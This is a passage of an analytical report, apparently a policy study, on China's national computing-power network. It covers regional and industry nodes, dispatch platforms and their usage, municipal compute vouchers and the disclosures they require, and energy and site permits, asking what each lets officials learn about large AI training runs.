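The companies that run the market side are mostly state-controlled too. In Gansu the node belongs to the local branches of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, according to the provincial newspaper's *甘肃获批建设国家算力互联互通区域节点* (2026). Guizhou adds the provincial grid company to these three carriers, and the communications regulator leads construction, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026) on the provincial government's website. In Shaanxi the regulator applied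 for the node, and the organisations that will build it include a provincial data company, China Telecom's branch and the industry department, according to *陕西入选国家算力互联互通区域节点* (2026).

A carrier can therefore own data centers, run the node where its competitors list their capacity, and resell both its own capacity and theirs. Private cloud companies may be reluctant to list their best machines under this arrangement.

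### Seventeen nodes on paper

On 28 August 2026, MIIT published the list of 17 regional nodes: Beijing, Hebei, Shanxi, Inner Mongolia, Liaoning, Heilongjiang, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Fujian, Hubei, Guangdong, Chongqing, Sichuan, Guizhou, Shaanxi, Gansu and Ningxia. 张 (2026), in *陕西拿下“算力新牌照”*, warns against confusing them with the eight national hubs, which determine where large data centers go.

Every hub region has at least one of the new nodes, but 14 of the 31 provincial-level regions have none. Jiangsu has no node, yet it was among the first ten regions to connect to MIIT's monitoring platform, so the ministry can evidently monitor a province's capacity without a local node to trade it.

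Approval of a regional node is an early step. Hebei's node went into use on 12 September, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家算力互联互通区域（河北）节点正式启用* (2026). Hubei's was to start at a conference in Wuhan on 18 to 20 November, the same newspaper reported in *国家算力互联互通区域（湖北）节点即将启动* (2026). In mid-October the central government had still not issued detailed operating rules for regional nodes, according to Hubei Daily's *湖北搭建国家算力互联互通“立交桥”* (2026). An industry source told the newspaper that a new node should build up its abilities while it waits for the policy.

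Industry nodes are further behind. *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布* (朱 and 李, 2026) reported in late November that more than 400 companies had applied in 245 consortia, and that MIIT had chosen 38 of them for a list of nodes to develop. A consortium of China Southern Power Grid, China Telecom and a state electricity producer won the place for the power-grid industry and aims to finish its node in 2027.

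Applicants had to be substantial organisations. Shanghai's notice on industry nodes (2026) required a node's builder to have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan and its operator to hold a telecom licence, unless the operator was a public institution.

According to CAICT, the national platform had gathered a little over 100 EFLOPS under the identifiers in April 2026. China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of March, so the identifiers covered about 5% of it, or less if CAICT's figure includes ordinary processors. The National Data Administration's separate platform was already monitoring 72%, so the state could observe far more capacity than it could find by identifier.

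### Which jobs can travel

Xia Lixue, head of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence (无问芯穹), explained in *算力网建设序幕拉开* (2026), a feature in the newspaper 中国证券报, that the network moves jobs, their data and their results, rather than computing power itself. The user specifies the kind and number of accelerators, and perhaps a deadline and a budget. Dispatch software compares the request with available capacity, chooses a center and sends it the program, usually packed in a "container" with the supporting software it needs. The center loads the data, runs the job and returns the output.

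Whether a job can go to a distant center depends first on how long it can wait. In *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, Wang and Wu (2026) interview Zhang Xianghong, who leads a national working group on data infrastructure standards. Zhang compares the network to a highway where remote surgery gets the emergency lane, while model training and film rendering can queue with the trucks.

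Signals between any two of the eight hubs take at most 20 milliseconds. That delay is negligible for a training run that lasts a month, so in terms of latency, the runs that matter most for oversight are among the easiest jobs to send to Gansu or Ningxia.

Splitting one run between two places is much harder, because the accelerators have to exchange corrections after every batch. Suppose that a developer is training a model with 100 billion parameters and puts half of the 10,000 accelerators from the earlier example in each of two cities. A line of 100 gigabits a second connects them. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a batch of 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 calculations. Together the accelerators achieve 4 × 10^18 a second and finish the batch in 1.5 seconds. Then the two halves have to exchange corrections for all the parameters. At 16 bits each,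 these come to 1.6 × 10^12 bits, and sending them takes

1.6 × 10^12 ÷ 10^11 = 16 seconds.

The accelerators would spend more than nine-tenths of their time waiting. On a line of 400 gigabits a second, the speed Hubei is using for its main routes, they would still wait almost three-quarters of the time. Developers can rent more lines, compress the corrections or exchange them less often, and Chinese companies are working on the connection itself. According to CAICT, China Telecom and Huawei linked sites about 100 kilometers apart for training, with a delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Light needs about 1 millisecond to travel that distance through fiber and back, so the remaining problem is the line's capacity rather than its delay.

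For now it is far simpler to send the whole run to one center, which also makes it easier to notice.

The training data also has to be sent to the machines. A petabyte, which is plenty for text but not for video, takes 22 hours on a 100-gigabit line. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company 九章云极, told 中国证券报 that such a line between Jinan and Beijing might have cost over a million yuan a year two years earlier and now costs 200,000 to 300,000. Neither the transfer time nor the rent is a serious obstacle for a month-long run, but they matter more for short jobs that use a lot of data. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, warned in the same newspaper that long distances between data and machines waste a lot of resources.

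### Chips that don't speak the same language

Incompatible chips may be a bigger problem than distance. Software written for Nvidia's accelerators won't run on Huawei's without changes. CAICT describes large costs for rewriting code when a company moves a model from one maker's chips to another's. Xia counted more than ten types of chip in China's computing centers, with different programming tools and ways of communicating with one another.

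This makes the official comparison with electricity misleading in one important respect. A factory can use current from any power station, but a developer whose code runs only on Nvidia chips can't use 10,000 P of idle capacity on other chips. *国内外算力网与电力网、通信网建设及运营模式比较研究* (景, 张 and 李, 2026), a comparison of computing, power and telecom networks, concludes that China can't copy the power grid's model wholesale, partly because computing standards have yet to converge.

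MIIT treats this as unfinished research. Its list of technical challenges for companies and institutes, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单* (2025), includes a system for managing jobs across regions and different chips. It also includes a platform, targeted for 2026, that would keep 10,000 accelerators training stably for at least 30 days. The interconnection plan goes further, expressing hope for single clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 accelerators of different makes, all training one model.

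Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national research center for high-performance computers, told 中国证券报 for *算得快更要用得好* (2025) that computing centers have different operators, owners and business models, and that the commercial problems may be harder to solve than the technical ones.

### Who does the dispatching

The national supercomputing internet (国家超算互联网) is the oldest large example with published usage figures. It links supercomputing and AI centers and sells time on them through one website. More than 30 centers had joined by August 2025, and a core site with tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators opened in Zhengzhou in July 2026. By late August, the network had 250,000 accelerators and 3.5 million processor cores, according to the technology site 钛媒体's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026). If each accelerator delivered 1 P, that would be more than a tenth of China's AI capacity, but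 many Chinese chips are slower.

The telecom carriers have their own dispatch systems, such as China Telecom's Xirang (息壤) and China Mobile's "brain" for computing and networks (算网大脑), which send jobs to the carriers' own data centers and to those of partners. In August 2025 China Mobile put its total computing capacity of all kinds at 61 EFLOPS, including capacity from several dozen outside suppliers. Wang and Wu report that its Hubei branch also takes in other owners' idle machines so that AI start-ups can get computing power without a large investment.

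Cities and provinces also run platforms, often with a carrier or a local state company. Shenzhen's is one of the biggest. When CAICT described it in 2026, it had brought together over 130 pools of machines from across the country, with more than 17,000 P of AI capacity.

The National Data Administration has begun to connect these operators to the platform it runs with the NDRC. More than 20 dispatch organisations joined in late August 2026, 第一财经 reported. They include the supercomputing internet, whose tasks include building the dispatch platform and drafting standards. Ningxia's regional platform also joined and will test two standards for measuring computing power and its efficiency, according to China News Service's *宁夏算力监测调度平台接入全国一体化算力网* (2026). The central government is linking organisations that already send jobs, so it doesn't need to send them itself. The platform is still a trial.

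### How much goes through the platforms

Operators publish the capacity that they can reach much more readily than the work that they have sent to it. The local platforms show the difference:

| Platform | Capacity | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, January 2026 | Manages nearly 20,000 of over 120,000 P | None published with the figure |
| Shenzhen, 2026 report | Over 17,000 P of AI capacity | A start-up's training run in Guizhou; a model for the city's courts |
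| Hubei, September 2026 | Monitors over 7,000 P; can call on over 1,000 P elsewhere | 18 providers connected |
| Sichuan, 2026 report | Over 540 P from China Mobile | Just over ten customers ordering online |

Shanghai offers the best test of how centralised the control is. It is one of China's richest and best-organised cities, and companies there had been filling in forms about their data centers since 2022. Yet the municipal platform managed about a sixth of the city's capacity, according to the city government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026). The rest reached users in other ways or was used by its owners.

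Hubei's platform could monitor more, about two-fifths of the province's 18,000 P, according to the news site 华侨网's *湖北省算力产业生态大会在武汉举行* (2026), though monitoring a machine involves much less control than managing it.

Sichuan's numbers are small but useful because they come with a description of the work. China Mobile and the provincial platform first put identifiers on the company's machines so the platform could monitor them. They then worked out which machines could accept outside jobs, and finally opened a section for Sichuan in China Mobile's online store. The section had a little over ten customers, including a logistics company. The 540 P would take almost a year and a half to complete the 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example, even if every accelerator worked on it.

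The Shenzhen start-up is the clearest reported example of how the network is meant to be used. The company, which grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used Shenzhen's platform to train a large model on machines in Guizhou. To arrange this, the platform's operator must have known who the customer was, which machines it was getting and at least roughly what it wanted them for. Somebody could therefore have answered nearly all of the five questions for that run. CAICT, a ministry institute, knew enough about the case to publish it as a success story.

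National figures are harder to interpret. The supercomputing internet supplied about 10 billion core-hours in 2024, equal to 1.1 million processor cores working all year. But the core-hour is a unit from scientific computing and doesn't show how much of the work was for AI.

李 put the use of public AI computing services at 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025. A card-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour. The article doesn't make clear whether the figure covers a single year. If it does, it equals about 160,000 accelerators rented around the clock. At 1 P each, they would amount to between a tenth and a fifth of China's AI capacity during 2025. The example training run needs about 7 million card-hours, so the total would be enough for about 200 such runs. But the figure appears to include ordinary cloud rentals, in which a customer signs a contract with a cloud company and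 no public platform sends the job anywhere.

MIIT's own marketplace grew from over 1,000 registered companies and 100 providers in July 2025 to over 10,000 companies and 200 providers by September 2026, with more than 2,000 products on offer. These figures don't show how many of the companies bought anything. In its report on the September conference, 人民邮电报 announced a new stage of nationwide dispatch, but also listed putting unified dispatch into practice among the platform's next steps.

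### How busy the machines are

If dispatch worked well, few accelerators would sit idle while users waited for them. Xia said in June 2026 that China's AI centers used less than 60% of their capacity on average. Fang said that most customers, apart from the developers of large base models, rarely exceed 20% utilization in a single application. He compared them to people who rent a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. Both men sell services meant to reduce this waste, so they have a reason to emphasize it, but their figures are plausible.

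The two percentages also measure different things. A center that has rented out all its accelerators can look full even if its customers leave most of them idle. Rack occupancy is a third measure, and idle servers can raise it. National rack occupancy was 71.4% at the end of June 2026, according to 今日热点网's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), an advertisement for a conference.

The most impressive claim, made by a manager at Sugon's Henan subsidiary in Xinhua's *织就算力经纬 赋能未来发展* (2026), is that better coordination between centers had raised use across the supercomputing internet from less than 50% to full load. The subsidiary helps run the Zhengzhou site. A year earlier, the reported improvement averaged 40%. At literal full load, no machine would be free for the next job, so he probably meant very high demand.

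High demand would be no surprise. Tencent's spending on equipment and other investments rose by only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, less than it had planned. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company had long been unable to get the accelerators it wanted to buy. China therefore had idle accelerators while a very large buyer was short of them. Tang still considered the shortage unsolved in June 2026. He called matching jobs to machines a very complex optimisation problem, especially when a cluster contains different chips, and he planned to make better use of Tencent's machines and buy more Chinese chips.

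### Market, utility or command

Officials often say computing power should become as easy to use as water or electricity, while the NDRC says market forces will be decisive. Some foreign readers may picture a ministry assigning accelerators to favored companies. These are three different systems. A public utility has to serve everyone who qualifies, usually at a price a regulator approves. In a marketplace, owners decide what to list and whom to serve, and users choose among them. Under allocation by order, an official decides who gets the machines and can take them away from somebody else.

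The evidence fits a marketplace that the state organises and partly owns. Providers apply to join. Under Shanghai's call for partners, suppliers must place their resources in the platform's dispatch system, but joining is voluntary, and the city may offer them money as well as customers. In Hubei, the manager of a computing center in a remote mountain county told Hubei Daily that he used to struggle to get customers and hoped the node would make his center easier to find.

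Users also keep a good deal of control. Fang argued that customers, who care most about the cost, should decide how to combine capacity from several providers and will build their own systems to do it. Users of the supercomputing internet already work with about three centers at once on average, according to Cao. Using several centers makes it harder for an official to add up one developer's use, and if the developer combines the capacity itself, no platform has the total.

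The comparison to a utility describes an ambition more than a set of rules. The node scheme includes no duty to serve and no fixed tariff, and the interconnection plan contains only a promise of better systems for measuring, pricing and trading computing power. Vouchers make computing power cheaper for some users but don't oblige providers to serve them.

If capacity were allocated by order, there should be signs of users being refused, displaced or moved up the queue. The accounts from Shenzhen, Sichuan and Hubei contain no such case. The closest to priority is in Xinhua's report from a data center near Chengdu, where staff immediately matched a technology company's urgent request for training capacity. The center's general manager said that the platform sends demanding jobs to idle machines in various parts of the country, so by that description nobody lost a place. The staff's role in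 the matching also suggests that the process is less automatic than the word "dispatch" implies.

This is weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because state media and platform operators have good reason to publish successes, and a company that lost its accelerators to a better-connected rival would be unwise to complain to a newspaper. Tencent's shortage is stronger evidence. A government that allocated computing power by order could have tried to direct idle machines to Tencent, one of the country's most important AI developers, but Tang described the company dealing with the shortage on its own.

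The state has other ways to apply pressure. CAICT reports that Shanghai uses strict supervision of operational security to bring computing centers into the interconnection system, and requires dispatch platforms to go through a filing procedure for new telecom services. The authorities can therefore influence who may run a dispatch business, even if they don't choose its customers. The state also controls the three big carriers through ownership. If officials wanted to reserve 10,000 accelerators for a particular developer, instructing China Telecom to do so would be simpler than using the node scheme, and the instruction wouldn't have to appear in any marketplace.

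## How compute vouchers work and what applicants disclose

The authorities can also influence who uses computing power by openly paying part of the bill. Many Chinese cities and provinces issue compute vouchers (算力券), which are subsidies for companies, universities and research institutes that rent AI capacity. In most places the voucher is a refund. The customer rents and pays for accelerators, then sends officials proof of how it used them. In Shanghai, for example, a company that files its own claim has to state how many parameters its model has and when each training job started, to the second.

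### Who can claim, and how much

Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers in July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Shenzhen calls its version "training vouchers" (训力券) and spends up to 500 million yuan a year on them, Huanqiu reported. The city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) sets out the terms in its application guide, *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025). Beijing has municipal rules for 2026 and a separate scheme in its Economic-Technological Development Area, which publishes its own guide. Jiangxi and Liaoning provinces started smaller schemes in the second half of 2026. Jiangxi's voucher rules took effect in August, and 第一财经 reported Liaoning's terms in October.

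| Scheme | Share of the rent | Cap per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Up to 30%; up to 100% for at most a year for young, small firms | None stated for ordinary leases |
| Shenzhen | Up to 50%; 60% for firms less than a year old | 10 million yuan a year |
| Beijing, city | 10% to 50%, depending on the type of applicant | 300,000 to 30 million yuan |
| Beijing, development area | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan a year |
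| Liaoning | Up to 30% | 2 million yuan a year |
| Jiangxi | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan a year |

Beijing's range is so wide because the city runs four tracks. A research institute working on AI agents or AI for science can recover half its costs, up to 30 million yuan. A company whose only qualification is a newly filed model can recover at most 10% of its costs, with a cap of 300,000 yuan.

Applicants have to be local. Shanghai requires them to operate in the city, and the development area in Beijing pays only organisations active within its 225 square kilometres. They also have to rent from an unrelated company. In Beijing, this means that neither side may own any of the other, share directors or senior managers with it, or have an agreement to split profits or risks. This is presumably meant to stop a company from renting machines to itself and billing the city, but it also excludes any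 technology company that trains its models on its own group's cloud.

Some cities screen the providers too. According to 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025), a provider needs a telecom licence from MIIT, at least 300 P of AI capacity at FP16, and a platform that logs how much each customer uses. Three hundred P is about the capacity of 300 H100 accelerators, so a fairly small provider can qualify. Liaoning requires only 50 P, but the provider must register on the provincial computing platform.

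Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, offers 50 million yuan a year in compute vouchers. Customers have to buy their computing power through the city's monitoring and dispatch platform at Horinger, according to China Daily's *Financial support to boost Hohhot's computing and AI industries* (2025). The platform can therefore hold a record of both the sale and the subsidy. At an assumed rental price of 10 yuan an hour, 50 million yuan would pay for about 570 accelerators running all year. 廉 (2026) puts the city's total capacity at 125,000 P, nearly all of it for AI, so the vouchers could pay for roughly half of one percent of it.

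### From application to payment

In Shanghai the customer normally pays first. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会), which also surveys the city's data centers, planned four rounds of applications for 2026, the first from 8 to 27 May. District officials check that the documents are true and complete and send their opinion to the commission within a week of the deadline. An accounting firm has to audit the spending, and reviewers can inspect the computer logs.

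The development area in Beijing uses a similar process. Officials check the documents, experts assess them, and an outside auditor reviews the accounts of the companies due to receive money. Officials then publish the companies' names and pay them if nobody objects. Shenzhen and Jiangxi also publish their lists, so outsiders can learn who received a subsidy, but not what was in the application.

These refunds come months after the computing they cover. The development area accepted claims for the first half of 2026 from 31 August to 20 September. A developer could have trained a model in January and February and started selling it before any official saw the claim.

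Shenzhen reverses the order. The customer signs a contract with an approved provider, then asks the city for a voucher. The customer gives the voucher to the provider as part of the payment, and the provider claims the money from the city when the work is done. Officials may therefore see the contract before the training starts, although a customer can also apply for a voucher for a contract already under way. The bureau allows itself 60 working days to decide on the voucher and, under its 2026 redemption guide, another 60 to decide on the provider's claim.

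### A lease in Shenzhen

Suppose a two-year-old company in Shenzhen rents 500 accelerators for 90 days to train a model, at the assumed 10 yuan an hour. The bill is

500 × 24 × 90 × 10 = 10.8 million yuan.

The voucher covers half of the 10.8 million yuan bill. The company pays the provider 5.4 million yuan, and the provider later collects the other half from the city. If the accelerators match those in the earlier example, they deliver 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute in the 10^25 FLOP run.

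To get the voucher, the company has to submit:

- an application form and its business licence;
- the contract, which must state the fee and the specific training or inference work;
- a stamped description of how it will use the computing power;
- degree certificates or professional titles for the project leader and two main team members, with proof that they work full-time in Shenzhen;
- its audited accounts for the previous year and a tax certificate;
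- a signed declaration and its consent to an audit;
- ethics or safety approvals, if the project needs them.

When the provider claims its share, it adds its own accounts and tax certificate, the final invoice, proof that the customer paid its half, service records and interim training results. It also supplies any ethics approvals, signs a declaration and consents to an audit. The customer has to help by describing the training and its intended use.

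Shenzhen also limits what the computing can be used for. The 2025 guide covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with inference (running the model) to check interim results. A company that rents machines to serve a finished chatbot doesn't qualify. An approved application is therefore a signed statement that someone is training a model. The bureau's 2026 checklist for reviewers refers more loosely to "training and application", so the city may be relaxing this limit.

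The cap makes the scheme less useful for finding big runs. A voucher covers half of a company's bill, up to 10 million yuan, so a company that has submitted contracts worth 20 million yuan has no financial reason to show the city any more. The 10^25 run would cost about 70 million yuan at the assumed price. A voucher would cover a seventh of that, and the city's file may contain less than a third of what the company rented.

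### Logs, parameters and model names

Shanghai's forms come closest to a register of training runs. A company that applies for itself fills in a table with one line per job, giving the type and number of accelerators, the name of the task, the model's parameters, the tokens of training data, the start and end times, and the name of the log file. Applicants must bring the logs and software for searching them to the review, so that officials can check any line on the spot.

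The commission's sample table shows a company renting 128 Nvidia A800 accelerators for 90 days. The company uses 10,190 of the 11,520 available accelerator-days, or 88%, on five jobs. An A800 has a top speed of about 0.31 P at FP16, so at 40% efficiency the five jobs would total 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a ninetieth of the 10^25 FLOP run.

An official could also check the table against itself. One of the jobs trains a model with 9 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens and uses 1,523 accelerator-days. At six calculations per parameter per token, the training should take

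6 × 9 × 10^9 × 25 × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

At 40% efficiency, however, the accelerators would have performed 1.6 × 10^22 operations, twelve times as many. The gap doesn't matter here because the sample is invented, but in a real application it could mean that the machines were idle most of the time, that the developer trained on the same data many times, or that somebody overstated the hours. The commission gives reviewers the information they need to make this comparison but doesn't tell them to make it.

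On a second form, applicants give each model's name, its intended purpose and the accelerators used. On a third, they list the members of the core research team with their ages, degrees and duties. The audit report must include the company's unified social credit code, its three largest shareholders and the rent it paid each provider for each type of chip. The shareholders' names could help officials connect subsidiaries of the same developer. The template's examples of chips include Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, so Shanghai evidently expected to subsidise the use of foreign accelerators.

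These are blank forms, and the completed ones aren't public. A provider may also apply for its customers through the city's dispatch platform, in which case the paperwork may differ.

Beijing asks for less information about individual computing jobs, but it requires proof that the applicant has filed or registered its model with the authorities. From a single file, Beijing officials can therefore link the model's registration to the developer's credit code, the provider's name and the amount of computing used, which they can't do from the list of generative AI services alone. Developers of open-source projects don't have to apply. They publish the project on an approved platform, such as Baidu's or Alibaba's cloud, and if the project is selected, the platform sends the city the contract and details of the project's computing use.

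| Question | Shanghai (own application) | Shenzhen | Beijing, city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Provider's name, but no field for the data center's address | Approved provider able to serve Shenzhen | Provider's name and its statement that the machines comply with city policy |
| What | Type and number of accelerators for each job | Whatever the contract and service records contain | Amount of capacity in the contract |
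| Who | Credit code, main shareholders, research team | Business licence, project leader and two colleagues | Credit code, addresses, contact person |
| How much | Accelerator-days for each job, with logs | Final bill and service records | Use and cost, from the provider's system |
| For what | Task, model name, parameters and training data | Specific training or inference work, interim results | Project and its purpose, proof of model filing |

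The location of the machines is the hardest thing to learn from a voucher, although it is the easiest to learn from a data center survey. If a company in Shanghai rented machines in Gansu, the commission's forms would show only who sent the bill, though the contract may contain more information.

Beijing won't accept contracts that contain classified information, and applicants have to remove secrets from everything else they submit. A military project would presumably never appear in these files.

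### Vouchers for models and data

Shanghai's July 2025 measures subsidise AI models and training data as well as computing power. They include 300 million yuan for model vouchers, which cover up to half of a company's contract to use someone else's AI model, and 100 million yuan for data vouchers, which cover up to 30% of a contract to buy training data. Each type of voucher is capped at 5 million yuan. Together with the compute vouchers, these budgets total 1 billion yuan, which is probably why GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) gives that figure for compute alone.

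In August 2026 the city's planning commission made all three vouchers part of a plan to encourage private investment, 第一财经 reported. The plan supports private companies that rent AI capacity to train and apply large models, and encourages universities and state-owned companies to use computing capacity that private firms have built. 第一财经's report mentions no new money. A month earlier the city had offered much larger sums to manufacturers and their suppliers. 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026) promises up to 40 million yuan for renting accelerators to develop industrial models.

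A model voucher gives the city different information from a compute voucher. The audit form lists which model a company used, such as one from MiniMax, and how many tokens it processed. This shows who buys AI services, but not who trains models. Other places are starting to offer similar subsidies. 许 (2026) reported in *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* that Jiangsu introduced vouchers for tokens, data and models in October 2026. If more provinces subsidise tokens, officials will learn more about the use of AI and relatively less about its development.

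### Cheap computing for small firms

On 2 April 2026, MIIT started a national campaign to make computing power cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. By the end of 2028, it wants a low-cost service system that reaches at least ten of the 15 industries in the official definition of such companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes inclusive computing power* (2026). Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026) notes that the campaign covers capacity for training as well as inference. The ministry proposes "computing power banks" and "supermarkets", as The Manila Times' *MIIT launches plan to boost computing power for SMEs, drive intelligent transformation* (2026) reported, and encourages pools of machines reserved for small firms.

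Shanghai cites the campaign as a basis for its June 2026 call for computing partners, which is open to users as well as suppliers. The city's data bureau and communications administration require users to have a definite need for computing power and a plan for what they will develop with it. The requirement gives officials another way to learn a company's purpose before it uses the computing power.

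### How the money goes astray

Small firms can find it hard to use the subsidies meant for them. Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, requires applicants to have had revenue of at least 5 million yuan in the previous year or a team of at least 20 people, according to 虎嗅's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026). Most teams of fewer than ten therefore can't apply. The article adds that many AI companies mainly pay for tokens but get vouchers for raw computing power, which they can't use. Vouchers may also be valid only on local platforms, where the cost of adapting software can cancel out the discount. The city of Wuhan has since planned 100 million yuan of vouchers open even to individual founders, according to 钛媒体's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券”*.

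Some vouchers go unspent. Shenzhen deducts any amount a customer fails to redeem in one year from that customer's limit for the next, a rule it would hardly need if everyone redeemed on time. The cities announce their budgets, which are upper limits, much more readily than the amounts they pay out. Jiangxi will lower its 20% rate if approved claims exceed the money available.

虎嗅 also describes inflated use as a loophole but names no case. The rules suggest that officials are worried about false prices and fake transactions. Beijing requires prices in line with the market, which makes it harder for two companies to agree on a false price and share the subsidy. Jiangxi can ask the provider to confirm that a transaction took place, and it threatens to recover the money and bar the applicant. Shanghai's logs show that a job ran, but a company could still run pointless jobs to fill them.

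Paying only for completed work protects cities against contracts under which little computing is ever delivered. 中国新闻周刊's *37亿大单，到账为0* (2026) describes a computing agreement worth 3.69 billion yuan that a subsidiary of the listed company 海南华铁 signed in March 2025. The company ended it seven months later without having received any orders. The agreement involved no voucher, and it would have earned nothing under rules like Beijing's, because the city pays only for computing that the provider has delivered. 海南华铁 had also withheld the customer's name from investors as a commercial secret, whereas a voucher applicant has to give the city the names of both parties to the contract.

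Providers may end up with part of the subsidy even when everyone is honest. Demand for AI computing in China grew by 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew by 128%, according to CAICT figures in the same article. When accelerators are that scarce, a provider can raise its price, knowing that the city will pay part of it. But state-owned computing centers complain that subsidies for users don't cover the cost of building and replacing machines, according to 虎嗅.

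There seems to be no published study of whether vouchers lead companies to train models they otherwise wouldn't have. Jiangxi's rules call for yearly evaluations, but its scheme is only months old. Qingdao's platform has arranged over 130 million yuan of computing sales, according to 王明明's 2026 article on the city, but some of the buyers would surely have rented machines anyway. Shenzhen could run a better test because it pays only customers who spend at least 500,000 yuan a year. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold, though they would have to watch for firms that spend a little extra to qualify.

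### How many developers the vouchers reach

Vouchers cover a small share of China's computing rental market. Their budgets total about 1.5 billion yuan across Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing's development area, Hohhot, Wuhan (a planned 100 million) and Guiyang (140 million, according to 虎嗅). 中国新闻周刊 puts the expected size of the market in 2026 at 260 billion yuan. If vouchers pay 30% of each bill, these budgets would support about 5 billion yuan of rentals, or less than 2% of the market. Five times the budget would support less than 10%. The market figure also excludes accelerators that companies buy for their own use.

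Shanghai may be an exception. If vouchers cover 30% of rental costs, its 600 million yuan budget would support 2 billion yuan of rentals, enough at the assumed price to run 23,000 accelerators all year. If each delivers 1 P, that is almost a fifth of the city's capacity. The real share is probably lower, because vouchers cover up to 100% of costs for some young firms and the city may not spend the whole budget. But the commission could still have detailed records of a substantial part of the AI training that local companies do on rented machines.

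The larger caps also bring bigger users into the voucher schemes. In 2024 Beijing paid a company at most 2 million yuan a year, and Shenzhen's limit was 3 million for small firms and 2 million for others. A research institute in Beijing can now claim 30 million yuan on a lease of 60 million. At the assumed price this buys 6 million accelerator-hours, or nearly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 10^25 FLOP run.

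Technology companies that train on their own accelerators can't claim vouchers, so the large developers most likely to appear in voucher files are research institutes and start-ups that train on other companies' machines. Even their records may be incomplete, because a start-up with subsidiaries in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing can claim in each city under a different credit code, and each city receives only the documents filed there.

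## How permits and chip rules steer capacity

A developer that trains on its own accelerators can stay off the dispatch platforms and can't claim vouchers. But it still needs a site, electricity and chips, and Chinese officials have a say in all three before training starts. Their permits therefore apply to the large technology companies that the newer dispatch and voucher systems tend to miss.

### Sites and electricity

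Planners direct large data centers to the hub regions. At the NDRC's June 2026 press conference, Li Chao called the current layout "8+10+3", meaning eight hubs and ten clusters, plus three regions that develop computing and power supply together. The hubs had more than 80% of national AI capacity in March 2026, but not all of that share reflects steering, because four of the eight surround the largest cities, where companies wanted to build anyway. A company can therefore follow the hub policy without moving its machines west. Shanghai alone had over 120,000 P in January, about as much as Hohhot in Inner Mongolia.

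Before building a large data center, the owner normally has to pass an energy-saving review (节能审查) and get a connection from the grid company. The NDRC's 2023 rules exempted a project from a separate review only if it would use less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year. Five million kilowatt-hours would run about 450 H100s around the clock for a year, not counting cooling. Any site large enough for frontier training would use far more electricity than that.

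The review gives officials early notice of a large site, its equipment and its expected electricity use, but much less information about its users. A company that plans to rent out racks may not know its customers yet, and a company building for itself has to justify its electricity use but doesn't have to justify its models.

Beijing tightened the energy conditions three times in 2026:

- In June the NDRC and the National Energy Administration encouraged data centers to connect directly to wind and solar plants, bypassing the public grid, according to The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026).
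- In July the same two bodies required companies to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, a first for a five-year energy plan, DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reported.
- On 8 November they issued guidance that sets stricter efficiency limits for the hubs and requires new intelligent computing centers to use at least 80% green electricity, according to *统筹算力网节能升级 筑牢绿色新型基础设施底座* (2026), a commentary credited to Xinhua's website.

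The efficiency limits concern power usage effectiveness (PUE), a center's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add 20% to the equipment's electricity use. The commentary doesn't give the new limits, and it's unclear from the wording whether the 80% rule applies outside the hubs. The government had already set 80% as a goal for the hubs in 2023, but a new center now has to meet it.

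For the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example, 80% of a year's electricity is about 90 million kilowatt-hours, before cooling. Supplying that would take 34 megawatts of wind capacity, if the turbines average 30% of their rated output. A small wind farm would be enough in Inner Mongolia, but an owner in central Shanghai would have a serious problem because the power would have to be bought from elsewhere. Li Chao mentioned direct solar lines combined with long-term wind contracts as one existing arrangement.

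Officials can use these rules to delay a large site, move it or make it more expensive, but they can't easily use them to choose between two developers whose sites need the same electricity.

### The review of overbuilding

The central government also used project approval to curb overbuilding by local governments. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the NDRC was assessing data centers nationwide after a three-year building boom. More than 100 projects had been cancelled in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Builders of projects planned after 20 March 2025 needed a power purchase agreement and had to meet a minimum level of use. Local governments could not take part in small projects.

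The condition on use is the most interesting one for oversight because it gives officials a reason to ask who will use the machines. A builder can't promise that its machines will be busy unless it has customers or plans to use them itself. Reuters did not report that builders had to name the users.

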